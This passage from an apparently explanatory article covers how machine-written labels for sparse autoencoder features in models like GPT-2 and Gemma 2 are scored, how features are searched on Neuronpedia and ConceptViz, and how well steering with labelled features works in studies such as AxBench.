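Here $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{s}$ are the averages. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real values, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Suppose a feature fires on the football position "tight end", with these invented strengths:

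| | Patriots | tight | end | Rob | Gronkowski | had | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 6 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Predicted from "the tight end position" | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Predicted from "American football" | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0.48 |

The broad label loses points because it also leads the scoring model to expect activity on the team and the player.

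Most of GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 neurons scored poorly. OpenAI reports that just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, scored at least 0.8. Part of the problem was that the neurons themselves were hard to explain. When Bills and colleagues searched one layer for directions that were easier to explain, the average score rose to 0.718, from 0.147 for that layer's neurons, according to Atkinson and Feucht. Some improvement was expected because the search optimised the directions for this score, but the size of the improvement is consistent with the case for looking at directions instead of neurons.

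Bills and colleagues also scored labels by replacing a neuron's real activations with the predicted ones as GPT-2 ran, then measuring how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. A label would score 1 if the probabilities stayed the same, and 0 if it was no more useful than substituting the neuron's average activation. This test took a lot of compute, so they mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

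Detection is simpler. The scoring model reads the label and several passages and picks the passages in which the feature should fire, without having to mark where. EleutherAI developed it to measure two kinds of error. For example, a feature might fire on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" would be too broad, because it covers many passages on which the feature doesn't fire, while "'stop' after 'don't'" would be too narrow, because it misses the passages with "won't".

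EleutherAI's 2024 test used 50 passages on which the feature fires, five from each tenth of its activation range, and 20 random passages on which it doesn't. The scoring model judged them in mixed groups of five. Suppose it gives these answers for one label:

| | Picked | Not picked |
|---|---|---|
| Feature fires (50 passages) | 40 | 10 |
| Feature doesn't fire (20 passages) | 2 | 18 |

The scoring model has found 40 of the 50 activating passages, or 80%, and correctly rejected 18 of the other 20, or 90%. The detection score is the average of the two, 85%, which is called balanced accuracy. Plain accuracy would be 58 out of 70, or 83%, but it can be misleading because the groups differ in size. A scoring model that picked every passage would have a plain accuracy of 71% but a balanced accuracy of 50%, no better than guessing. A detection score of 0.5 is therefore as bad as a simulation score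 of 0.

Researchers still use detection nearly unchanged. For example, *DLM-Scope* (2026), which applies SAEs to language models of a different design, uses a scoring prompt whose answer must be either the numbers of the matching passages or the word "None".

Fuzzing tests a label on individual tokens. The software highlights some tokens in each passage, and the scoring model decides whether the feature fires on them. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a label about football positions. Highlighting "tight end" in a passage is correct, but highlighting only "about" in a passage on offensive line coaches is wrong, even though the passage concerns football. A label that identifies the right tokens but not their context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so the two scores together are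 more informative than either alone.

Fuzzing scores from different sources aren't always comparable. EleutherAI's first version used passages where the feature fired, but highlighted the wrong tokens. Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* highlights random tokens in passages where the feature doesn't fire. That is probably an easier test, because the scoring model can often reject such a passage from its subject alone.

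People's judgments agree moderately well with all three methods. Paulo and colleagues had human raters grade how well 81 labels fitted a total of 700 passages, on a scale from 1 to 4. The rank correlation with the human grades was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. It was only 0.34 and 0.32 for two other automatic methods that take less compute.

None of the three methods properly scores a label for an output-centric feature. Paulo and colleagues found one such feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B. It makes the model write words about reputation, but the text that triggers it has no simple description. Its detection score was 0.6, not far above guessing. For such cases they proposed intervention scoring, which strengthens a feature while the model writes and measures whether the resulting text makes the label easier to predict. Features with low fuzzing scores did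 slightly better on this test on average, so some features that look uninterpretable from their top activations may have clear effects on the model's output.

### How Gemma 2 9B's features rated

Rajamanoharan and colleagues found JumpReLU, Gated and TopK features about equally interpretable in two sets of ratings, which Lieberum and colleagues reproduce in the technical paper for the first Gemma Scope collection. Each SAE had about 131,000 features and came from layer 9, 20 or 31 of Gemma 2 9B.

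For the human ratings, the researchers chose 81 SAEs, covering the three designs, three layers, three sites and three levels of sparsity. Five raters each judged one feature from every SAE, giving 405 ratings. The raters didn't know which design a feature came from. For each feature, they saw summary data and examples from its whole activation range. They answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether the feature was mostly monosemantic, and wrote a short description if they could.

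Each design had only 135 ratings, so a "Yes" share of around one half would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and the study could have missed a modest difference between designs. Raters also judged whether each feature seemed to have a single meaning, not whether a machine-written label for it was correct.

The automatic ratings covered far more features, 1,000 from each of 154 SAEs. Gemini Flash wrote a label from passages that activated the feature to different degrees, then used the label to simulate the activations. The average correlation between simulated and actual activations differed slightly between SAE designs and was higher for JumpReLU than for Gated, but scores varied much more among features of the same design.

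Gemini Flash predicted activations on the same passages it had used to write the label, this time without seeing the real activations. The scores therefore measure how well a label summarises its own examples, and are weaker evidence of how well it fits new text. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also scored an untrained, randomly initialised SAE, which did much worse but still had an average correlation clearly different from zero. A low positive score is thus weak evidence that a feature is meaningful.

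### Why inexpensive models write the labels

EleutherAI published its first results on labeling and scoring features in bulk on July 30, 2024, one day before Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope. Its software, which Paulo and colleagues now distribute as Delphi, uses free models for both tasks. The team estimated that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods.

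Most of the saving came from replacing simulation with detection and fuzzing. Scoring a million features on five passages each with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would cost an estimated $96,000 by simulation, but $2,540 by either detection or fuzzing.

Delphi also gives the labelling model ordinary text with the activating words marked, as in "he was <<over the moon>> to find", instead of a long list of tokens and numbers. In the version that Paulo and colleagues describe, Llama 3.1 70B reads 40 such examples of 32 tokens each, and labelling a million features costs about $200.

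The examples come from the feature's whole activation range. Labels written only from the strongest examples were more specific, but they failed to cover many weaker activations. Sampling evenly across the range made some labels too broad to be useful. Neuronpedia also lists a version of EleutherAI's method called *eleuther acts top20*, which, judging by its name, uses the top 20 activations. One of its labels uses 41 words to describe the suffix "-ers".

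Some features fire rarely or never, which leaves few or no examples to label them from. Paulo and colleagues ran a Gemma Scope SAE with 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B on 10 million tokens of web text, and 15% of the features never fired. On the Pile, the collection that Neuronpedia uses for its examples, only 1% never fired, although 15% fired fewer than 200 times.

Scoring costs more than labelling because the scoring model must read many more passages. Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost for 100,000 features, with 100 passages for each:

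| Scoring method | Llama 3.1 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, whole passage at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | $18,700 | $219,100 |

The cheaper form of simulation needs the model's probabilities for the prompt tokens. The providers of the leading closed models didn't make these available, so anyone using those models had to simulate one token at a time.

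At these prices, labelling the 30 million features of the first Gemma Scope collection with Llama would cost about $6,000. Scoring the labels would cost another $176,000 by detection, or about $66 million by token-by-token simulation with Claude. Scoring a label by detection costs about 29 times as much as writing it, which probably helps explain why so many labels on Neuronpedia have no score.

The cost of labelling also depends on which model writes the labels. In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that labelling a million features would cost $160 with GPT-4o mini and $3,400 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At those prices, labelling the 64 million Gemma 3 features on Neuronpedia would cost about $10,000 or $218,000, and a site would have to pay again each time it relabelled its features with a better method.

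Paying more for a labeling model may not improve the labels much. Larger models wrote better labels overall, but Paulo and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's labels scored only slightly higher than Llama 3.1 70B's, and that both scored about as well as a human's. They had developed their prompts for Llama, and think Claude might have done better with prompts written for it. The human comparison was also small, since in EleutherAI's first study one of the researchers labeled 35 features by hand, while the models labeled 350.

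## How does search find features, and what does it miss?

Neuronpedia has two main kinds of search. One compares the user's query with the features' labels, and the other runs a text through the model and lists the features that fire on it. The first misses features with poor labels. The second doesn't need labels, but it returns many features that have little to do with what the user had in mind.

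### Searching the labels

A search for "cat" also finds labels with words such as "feline" and "tabby", according to the setup instructions that Ecosyste.ms reproduces. The search compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large model turns the query into a list of 256 numbers, and the labels whose lists are most similar come first because texts with similar meanings have similar lists. Users can search every label on the site or only those for one release, model or SAE, as on Neuronpedia's *Gemma-2-2B* page.

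This search matches queries to feature labels, without using Gemma or the features' activations. If a flattery feature is labeled "positive adjectives", a search for "flattery" will probably miss it. A feature with a wrong label that mentions flattery will rank as high as one with a correct label. The site's developers knew from the beginning that labels were a weak point. *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research* called the machine-written ones "not currently amazing".

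### Running a text through the model

The second kind, Search via Inference, works like the test box on a feature page, but checks many features at once and lists those with the highest activations. One search can cover every layer.

Neuronpedia's older documentation shows a search on GPT-2 Small with a sentence about Dickens's *Great Expectations*. Users can select tokens in the text, and the site ranks features by their total activation on those tokens. For the novel's title, the top result was a feature that activates on the word "Great".

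In April 2025, Lin added a third tool, TopK Search by Token, described in *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast* (2025). It shows the strongest features for each token separately, so a user who cares about one word doesn't have to filter the results for the whole text. It can also hide features that fire on too much text, as well as the special token at the start of a text, whose activations can be high enough to obscure all the others. By default, the features that fire on the most tokens come first. In Lin's demonstration on a text about the Magna Carta, the top feature fired on 14 tokens and had the label "historical references". The tool's main drawback is that it searches only one dictionary at a time, such as `20-gemmascope-res-16k`, so the user has to choose a layer first.

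Neuronpedia saves the results of both kinds of text search so that a shared link loads without running the model again.

### One concept, searched both ways

Suppose someone wants to find a feature for flattery. They could search the labels for "flattery" or run the sentence "You ask such brilliant questions" through the model. The four features below, their labels and all the numbers are invented.

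| What the feature fires on | Label | Rank for "flattery" | You | ask | such | brilliant | questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the words "flatter" and "flattery" | "references to flattery" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: praise of the person addressed | "positive adjectives" | 900 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| C: questions | "questions and inquiries" | 20,000 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| D: most conversation | "common words in conversation" | 15,000 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

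The label search finds feature A, but feature B is somewhere among 900 results, more than anyone will look through. The text search finds B but not A, because the sentence never uses the word "flattery".

B's rank in the text search depends on how the results are sorted. C ranks first by highest activation, with 14 to B's 9. D ranks first by number of tokens, with five, and B is second with three. Hiding features that fire on too much text would remove D and leave B at the top of that list. B also ranks first if the user selects "brilliant" and "questions", because its activations on those words add up to 16, compared with 14 for C and 10 for D.

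Even then, the user may skip B because its label doesn't mention flattery. If they notice it, they can't tell from one sentence whether B responds to flattery in particular or to any compliment. The text must also contain the flattery itself, because a request that leads a chat model to flatter someone may not activate the feature until the model begins its answer.

Feature A is easier to choose by mistake, because its label is accurate and matches the query exactly. People seldom use the word "flattery" while flattering someone, so a detector based on A would miss nearly all flattery. It would also give false alarms on dictionaries and essays on manners.

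Real features can cause the same confusion. Feature 6473 in layer 9 of the Gemma 2 9B chat model has the label "phrases indicating agreement or alignment with previous information or findings". Someone studying whether chatbots agree with users too readily might well choose it. But a newer label on the same Neuronpedia page describes the feature as "consistent" or "compatible" followed by "with", a much narrower pattern that is unrelated to agreeing with anyone. For one GPT-2 Small feature on Neuronpedia, GPT-3.5 Turbo described the act of searching for something, while GPT-4o mini described the word "search".

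Many features may respond to the wording of a text. *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability* compares matched pairs of texts in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 9B and reports that specialist features in both models respond much more to syntax than to meaning.

### Do the labels of firing features make sense?

People who search by entering text still read the labels of the features that come up. A small course project tested how much those labels help, using 111 sentences of the form "The dog is a mammal". For each sentence, it took the five features that fired most strongly on the animal's name in the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, using the 16K residual-stream dictionary. It then used simple text matching to check whether each label mentioned the animal, its class (such as mammals) or animals in general.

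Only 94 of the 555 labels (17%) were relevant, and 78 of those mentioned only animals in general. Stronger activation didn't mean a more relevant label. The strongest feature's label was relevant for 13 of the 111 animals, and the second strongest feature's label was relevant for 31.

Text matching made the result look somewhat worse than it was. It would have rejected "equine" for a horse, and it did reject a label about seafood dishes that probably belonged to a feature for edible fish. The choice of layer may matter more. The project used the last layer, assuming the model's representation of the animal would be most mature there. But after that layer the model only has to score the next token, which in these sentences is "is". Many of the strongest features may therefore concern that token, so a label that seems irrelevant to dogs could be accurate. The project didn't compare the labels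 with the features' own top activations, so the 17% doesn't measure how many labels are correct. It does suggest that the top labels at the last layer will often reveal little about a sentence's subject.

### Why one concept returns many features

Searches often return several features that look almost the same. In Gemma 2 9B, Neuronpedia labels feature 6152 in layer 24 "'explain' and its variations" and feature 4640 in layer 28 ["explain" or "explanation"]. Google DeepMind trained each dictionary separately, and the residual stream carries much of the same information from layer to layer, so many dictionaries learn their own version of a feature. A concept with one feature in every 16K dictionary for Gemma 2 2B would have 78 results, one for each of three sites in each of 26 layers. Wider dictionaries add more results, partly through feature splitting.

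A long list of results is therefore poor evidence that a concept is important to the model. The duplicates also push less obvious features further down the list. Limiting the search to one dictionary removes most of the duplicates, but the user then has to guess which layer to search.

Features for the same subject can have opposite effects on the model's output. Two Gemma Scope residual-stream features, in layers 11 and 23, strongly promote "cat" and "cats" according to Neuronpedia's top logits. Feature 108809, from an MLP dictionary in layer 6 of Gemma 2 9B, is labeled "references to cats", but on its Neuronpedia page the ten tokens it most suppresses are all forms of "cat" or the word "feline". The label may correctly describe the text that activates the feature, but the feature's direct effect is to make "cat" less likely.

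### When a search finds nothing relevant

A failed search usually returns irrelevant top results instead of no results, because search ranks labels and some label always comes first. (A private copy of Neuronpedia returns no results until its owner adds an OpenAI key.) Irrelevant results are weak evidence that Gemma lacks the concept, since the right feature may have a bad label or be in one of the many dictionaries without pages on the site.

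The dictionary may also have no single feature for the concept. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) warn that in larger dictionaries, feature splitting and absorption can leave general features "missing or warped". A larger dictionary may therefore not help someone who can't find a general concept in a smaller one. SAEs also reconstruct activations imperfectly, so the model could use information that none of their features captures.

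A text search can also miss a feature because of its settings. Lin searched a Matryoshka SAE that David Chanin had trained for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, looking for a feature that fires on words starting with Z. Lin entered several such words in the token search and raised the limit on how often a feature may fire. A general "starts with Z" feature should fire on more text than a feature for "zebra", so a strict limit could have hidden it.

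Lin found a candidate feature and used the site's API to test it on 427 words starting with Z from a Scrabble list. It fired on all of them, which is strong evidence that it doesn't miss such words, at least for single words. He reports no test on words that start with other letters, so the feature could also fire on some of those. He says the result doesn't mean feature absorption is solved.

### ConceptViz

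*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines label search with checks on the features it finds. The tool uses the 16K residual-stream dictionaries for all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, along with Neuronpedia's labels and example texts. GPT-4o suggests clearer wording for a query, and the tool then compares the query with every label. It uses the same embedding model as Neuronpedia, but represents each text with 3,072 numbers.

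To help users choose a layer, it counts how many of the best 10, 100 and 1,000 matches come from each one. It ranks the layers by each count and averages the three ranks:

$$\text{AvgRank}(S) = \frac{r_{10}(S) + r_{100}(S) + r_{1000}(S)}{3}$$

Here $r_{10}(S)$ is the rank of SAE $S$ by its number of features in the top 10, and the other ranks are defined similarly. A layer that ranks first, fourth and seventh has an average of 4, and lower is better. But the average measures how many labels in a layer resemble the query, so a layer with ten near-duplicates can rank above a layer with one excellent feature.

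Once the user has chosen a layer, the tool draws a map that places features with similar labels close together. For a selected feature, it ranks sample passages by how strongly the feature fires on them and, separately, by how similar they are to the label. If the label is good, the two rankings should roughly agree. A passage with high activation but low similarity may show something the label leaves out, while the reverse suggests the label is too broad. This comparison probably works better for features that respond to subjects than for those that respond to single words or punctuation, because a passage can contain a comma without being about commas.

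In one example, a user searched for "plant" and chose feature 983 in layer 4, labelled "references to plants and plant-related topics". One passage, in which "plant" meant a factory, activated the feature strongly despite having little similarity to the label. The user typed in more text containing the word and concluded that the feature mainly recognises the word "plant", though it also has botanical associations. The last check was to steer the model by strengthening the feature, which made it write more about plants when it continued a sentence about a garden.

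A second example, on superheroes, shows why it helps to combine the two kinds of search. The label search led to feature 6610 in layer 11, "references to superhero characters and their narratives". The user then searched for other features that fire on names such as "Superman" and "Batman". One of them, feature 12945, fired most strongly on unrelated subjects. Another, feature 9638, responded to Harry Potter but not to Hercules or Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of Chinese legend. The user concluded that 9638 is specific to entertainment franchises, while 6610 represents heroes in general. Li and colleagues give evidence for the claim about 9638, but they don't describe testing 6610 on Hercules.

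They also ran a study with 12 computer science students who had done research on language models and knew something about SAEs. After 20 minutes of training, the participants had 20 minutes to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 to explore a subject of their own. They then answered ten questions rating the tool's parts, workflow and ease of use, and the average for each question was between 4.33 and 4.67 out of 5. One participant complained that relevant and irrelevant features weren't far enough apart on the map.

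The students liked ConceptViz, but they didn't try the same tasks with Neuronpedia or any other tool, and Li and colleagues don't report how many found a suitable feature for negative emotions. Their ratings therefore can't show whether ConceptViz finds better features than an ordinary label search.

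## Does steering with a labelled feature do what the label says?

Steering with a labelled feature sometimes does what the label says, but less often than the best-known demos suggest. Steering adds a feature's direction to the model's activations as it generates text. In the largest test on Gemma 2, steering towards the concepts in Neuronpedia's labels scored an average of 0.165 out of 2, while prompting the model to include the concept scored 0.894. Researchers have since got better results from steering by choosing features more carefully or relabelling them, though prompting still works best.

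### The formula, and why strength matters

Neuronpedia steers by simple addition unless the user picks another method, according to Neuronpedia's *Steering*, the site's guide to the tool. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation at the feature's layer, $\mathbf{d}$ is the feature's direction and $s$ is the strength, the model carries on with

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + s\,\mathbf{d}$$

The tool adds the same amount at every token, except that it skips special tokens, such as the one that marks the start of a text, unless the user ticks a box.

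Whether a steering strength is weak or strong depends on the size of the activation. Take the invented "French places" feature again, with direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), and a token whose activation is (4, −3, 12). The activation has length 13, and the feature is not active on it. Suppose this is the last layer, so the model only has to rescale the steered activation to length 13 and score the next token. The only two candidates are "Paris", whose row of the unembedding matrix is (1, 1, 0) as before, and "the", whose row is (0, 0, 1).

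| Strength | Steered activation | Angle from original | Score for "the" | Score for "Paris" | Chance of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, −3, 12) | 0° | 12.0 | 1.0 | 0.002% |
| 1 | (4.6, −2.2, 12) | 4° | 12.0 | 2.4 | 0.007% |
| 6.5 | (7.9, 2.2, 12) | 27° | 10.7 | 9.0 | 15% |
| 52 | (35.2, 38.6, 12) | 76° | 2.9 | 17.9 | over 99.99% |

At strength 1, the chance of "Paris" has quadrupled, but a reader wouldn't notice. At 6.5, half the length of the activation, "Paris" will appear fairly soon, but the model still picks "the" most of the time, so the sentence can stay coherent. At 52, the added direction outweighs everything the model had computed about the sentence. This happens at every token, so the model outputs "Paris Paris Paris".

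In a real model, the later layers also have to process the steered activations. At high steering strengths, these activations are unlike any that occurred in training, which is another reason the text becomes incoherent.

The useful range of steering strengths can be narrow. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, an attempt to make a Llama model talk about the Eiffel Tower, reports a small "sweet spot" at about half the size of a layer's typical activation. The best strength also varies by model, layer and feature. An example in Neuronpedia's guide multiplies a strength of 38.5 by 4, giving 154, for a layer 20 feature of Gemma 2 2B.

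### Adding is not the same as clamping

Anthropic's Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 demo in which a chatbot kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge, used a different operation called clamping. Clamping sets the feature to a fixed value $\alpha$, whatever its strength $f$ was on that token:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (\alpha - f)\,\mathbf{d}$$

Suppose the "French places" feature is active at strength 5 on one token and 0 on the next. Adding 8 raises these strengths to 13 and 8, while clamping to 8 sets both to 8. The difference matters most for suppression. Clamping to 0 removes the feature's contribution, while adding −8 takes the strengths to −3 and −8, which pushes both tokens in the opposite direction.

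*Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025), an illustrated introduction from Google, describes a cruder method of steering, which raises the feature's strength and then replaces the original activation with the SAE's reconstruction. This steers the model but also discards whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. In the earlier four-feature example, the model would lose the faint "cooking" signal even if the user had changed only "French places".

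### What a visitor can do, and what a good result is worth

Lieberum and colleagues' Gemma Scope demo lets beginners steer Gemma 2 2B and links to "Advanced Steering" for more control. Hussein and colleagues embed the demo in their introduction and suggest trying different features and strengths. In Neuronpedia's main steering tool, visitors can search for a feature by its label or enter its address, then set its strength with a slider. A negative strength pushes the model away from the feature. The tool shows the normal and steered models' replies to the same message side by side. Visitors can also combine features, fix the random seed to reproduce an output, and share the conversation as a link.

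Steering with a labelled feature can bring the label's topic into answers to unrelated questions. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) steered the Gemma 2 9B chat model with a layer 17 feature that they had labelled "alcohol". Asked how to say "good evening" in French, the model correctly answered "Bonsoir" and then advised the user to drink responsibly. With a "dinosaur" feature, it suggested names like "Dino Academy" for a YouTube channel about applying to graduate school.

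Replies like these are good evidence that the direction can make the model write about alcohol or dinosaurs, but much weaker evidence that the label describes the feature. Most Neuronpedia labels describe the text on which a feature fires, and steering doesn't test that, because it adds the direction whether or not the feature would have fired. The steering strength may also be far above any activation the feature reaches in ordinary use. People tend to share the features that work, so finding out how often labelled features steer as their labels suggest would require testing a large number of them without first picking the ones that work.

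### AxBench

For its SAE method, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) directly tests whether a Gemma Scope feature does what its label says. It uses the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B (layers 10 and 20) and 9B (layers 20 and 31), with 500 concepts for each of the four layers. The concepts are Neuronpedia's own labels, scraped in November 2024. GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o mini wrote most of them. Typical examples are "References to rental services and associated equipment" and "Layout attributes in a UI design context".

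One of the two tasks was concept detection, in which each method had to tell passages that contained a concept from passages that didn't. GPT-4o mini wrote the passages with the concept. To make the task harder, some of the passages without it used a related word in a different sense. The score is the chance that a method ranks a random passage with the concept above a random one without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

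In the steering task, the model answered ten ordinary instructions for each concept while the method tried to work the concept into the answer. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths, each a multiple of the feature's highest activation on Neuronpedia. They used five of the instructions to choose the best strength for that concept and the other five for the score. GPT-4o mini rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 for the concept ($c$), for relevance to the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

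$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give a score of 1.5, but any rating of zero makes the score zero. A model therefore scores zero if it ignores the question to talk about dinosaurs, or if it answers the question perfectly without mentioning them.

| Method | How it works | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | GPT-4o mini writes an instruction to include the concept (for detection, it rates the passage itself) | 0.929 | 0.894 |
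| LoReFT | trains a small edit to the activations | n/a | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | retrains the model (2B only, 20 concepts per layer) | n/a | 0.676 |
| LoRA | trains a small set of extra weights | n/a | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | trains one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | average activation with the concept minus the average without it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | the feature with that label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
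| SAE-A | the feature that best detects the concept in training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| LAT | main direction among differences between random pairs | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA | main direction of variation among examples with the concept | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | direction of a trained classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Supervised steering vector | trains a vector to make the example answers likely | 0.912 | 0.026 |

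Each answer scores either zero or at least 1, so an average of 0.165 means that at most about one steered answer in six scored above zero. In concept-by-concept comparisons, prompting beat the labelled SAE feature 94.5% of the time, and difference in means, which takes one subtraction, beat it 58.7% of the time. The SAE still ranked above five other methods, including SAE-A, that were given example texts for each concept.

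The two SAE rows are the most informative about labels. The labelled feature detected its own concept rather badly (0.695), while a feature chosen using 144 example texts did well (0.917). So the dictionary often had a good detector for the concept, but it was often a different feature from the labelled one. Wu and colleagues tried this selection partly to make up for weak labels. They say that Neuronpedia's labels lean towards individual tokens and miss more abstract meanings, and that this at least partly explains the SAE's poor results.

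But choosing the better detector didn't improve steering at all. If bad labels were the only problem, SAE-A should have steered much better than the SAE. The linear probe also had one of the worst steering scores, despite having nearly the best detection score. Evidently a direction that recognises a concept well can still be bad at producing it.

One sample answer illustrates the failures. The label was "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences", and the instruction was to explain natural selection. The steered model's answer described natural selection as "a resounding success" and praised the number of participants, as if it were a conference report. The judge gave it 1 for the concept, 1 for relevance and 2 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.2, which is much better than average.

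Wu and colleagues also tried clamping, which did worse than adding, with an average of 0.088. Oddly, clamping to a small value had about the same effect as clamping to a large one.

### Features that detect and features that produce

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that many of the features AxBench steered with were the wrong ones. They separate input features, which mainly detect something in the text, from output features, which mainly push the model to write something. They tell the two apart using two scores, which both start from the 20 tokens that the feature's direction most promotes.

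The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they run the model once on a neutral phrase, "In my experience,", with the feature strongly amplified. They find the token from the list that now ranks highest among the model's predictions, with rank $r$ and probability $p$, and compute

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{normal}}$$

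where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. Gemma 2's vocabulary is so large that the bracket is almost exactly 1 for any token the model might plausibly write. In practice the score is the extra probability that steering gives to the best token on the list. It takes about six seconds per feature and needs no example texts, and it doesn't use the label.

Two of their features show the difference:

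| | Layer 8, feature 9508 | Layer 22, feature 8827 |
|---|---|---|
| Most promoted tokens | forms of "primary" | forms of "hair" |
| Input score | 0.822 | 0 |
| Output score | 0.000005 | 0.808 |
| Low strength | no visible effect | no visible effect |
| Medium strength | no visible effect | "her hair a mess" |
| High strength | "school school school" | "hair hair hair" |

The first feature fires on the word "primary". Amplifying it makes the model behave as though it had just read that word, so it writes "school" rather than "primary". A label such as "the word 'primary'" would be correct but would mislead anyone steering with the feature. Amplifying the second feature makes the model write forms of "hair", but none of its top activating tokens is a form of that word, so a label based on them could easily miss this effect.

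Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Input scores were high in roughly the first half of the layers and output scores in the last third, and features in between tended to score low on both. Few features scored high on both, and even a high output score didn't guarantee that the model would write the most obvious word. One feature that scored high on both, whose top promoted token is "contact", made the model write "lenses" over and over.

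In their first test, dropping features with low output scores roughly doubled the number of promoted tokens in the steered text. This is less impressive than it sounds because the same list of tokens defines both the output score and the measure of success. AxBench is a better test, since its concepts come from the labels. These are the results for the 9B chat model:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
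| SAE, as AxBench reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues' rerun, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, same rerun, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, from AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, from AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, from AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement that makes SAEs competitive with supervised methods. They are comparing the third row with the first. But their own rerun already scored higher than the first row before they filtered out any features, and filtering improved on that rerun by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31.

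Arad and colleagues suggest that the higher starting point came from different instructions or an unstable judge. They had also switched the judge to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by their description they steered by feeding in the modified reconstruction rather than adding the direction. They also combined the ratings differently. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each answer's ratings and then averages over the answers. Arad and colleagues average each rating over the answers first and then take the harmonic mean, which never gives a lower score. Suppose one answer mentions the concept but ignores the question (2, 0, 2) and another answers the question but leaves out the concept (0, 2, 2). AxBench's method gives both answers zero. Averaging first gives (1, 1, 2), a score of 1.2. Steered models fail in these two ways, so the effect could be large. The scores for ReFT-r1, LoRA and prompting come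 from AxBench, which used the stricter averaging and a different judge, so it's hard to say how close the filtered SAE features came to them.

The filtered SAE score also covers only the concepts whose features passed the filter, while the other methods were scored on all 500. Arad and colleagues don't say how many concepts remained, but in their sample of random features, a threshold ten times lower already removed about 60%. The remaining concepts may have been easier for every method. For someone who wants to steer towards one particular concept, a low output score is a useful warning, but it doesn't supply a better feature.

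The reply explains a good part of AxBench's result without overturning it. The comparison within the reply's rerun is sound, and it supports the idea that many labelled features fail at steering because they detect their concept but don't produce it. But prompting still scored about twice as high as SAE steering.

### Relabelling the features

Jørgensen and Hansen went after the labels themselves. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with subjects such as "baseball", and looked for the feature that best matched each tag. A feature counts as detecting a post if it fires on a large enough share of the post's tokens. The match is then scored with a variant of the F1 score, a standard measure that combines missed cases and false alarms:

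$$F1^c = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of tagged posts the feature detects, $FN$ the number it misses, and $FP$ the number of untagged posts it detects. The weight $w$ depends on how common the tag is. With Jørgensen and Hansen's settings, it is about 10 for a tag on 1% of posts. At that weight, a feature that detected 60 of 100 posts tagged baseball and 10 untagged posts would score 0.46, compared with 0.71 if $w$ were 1. Jørgensen and Hansen then dropped rare tags and features with very low output scores, and kept the 50 best matches for each forum.

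For several of the forums, steering the Gemma 2 9B chat model with these features worked about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting. As a check, they also steered with 100 random features, using the original Neuronpedia labels, and got low scores similar to AxBench's. The improvement therefore probably didn't come just from a more favourable setup. They tuned the steering strength separately for each feature and present this as a change from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues describe doing the same for each concept.

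Some of the gain comes from simpler labels and has little to do with SAEs. A tag like "baseball" is simpler than most Neuronpedia labels, and prompting also did better with the tags. But on the concept rating alone, steering nearly caught up with prompting, so simpler labels can't explain the whole gain. The choice of features also mattered, since the selected features steered better than random ones even when both kept their old Neuronpedia labels.

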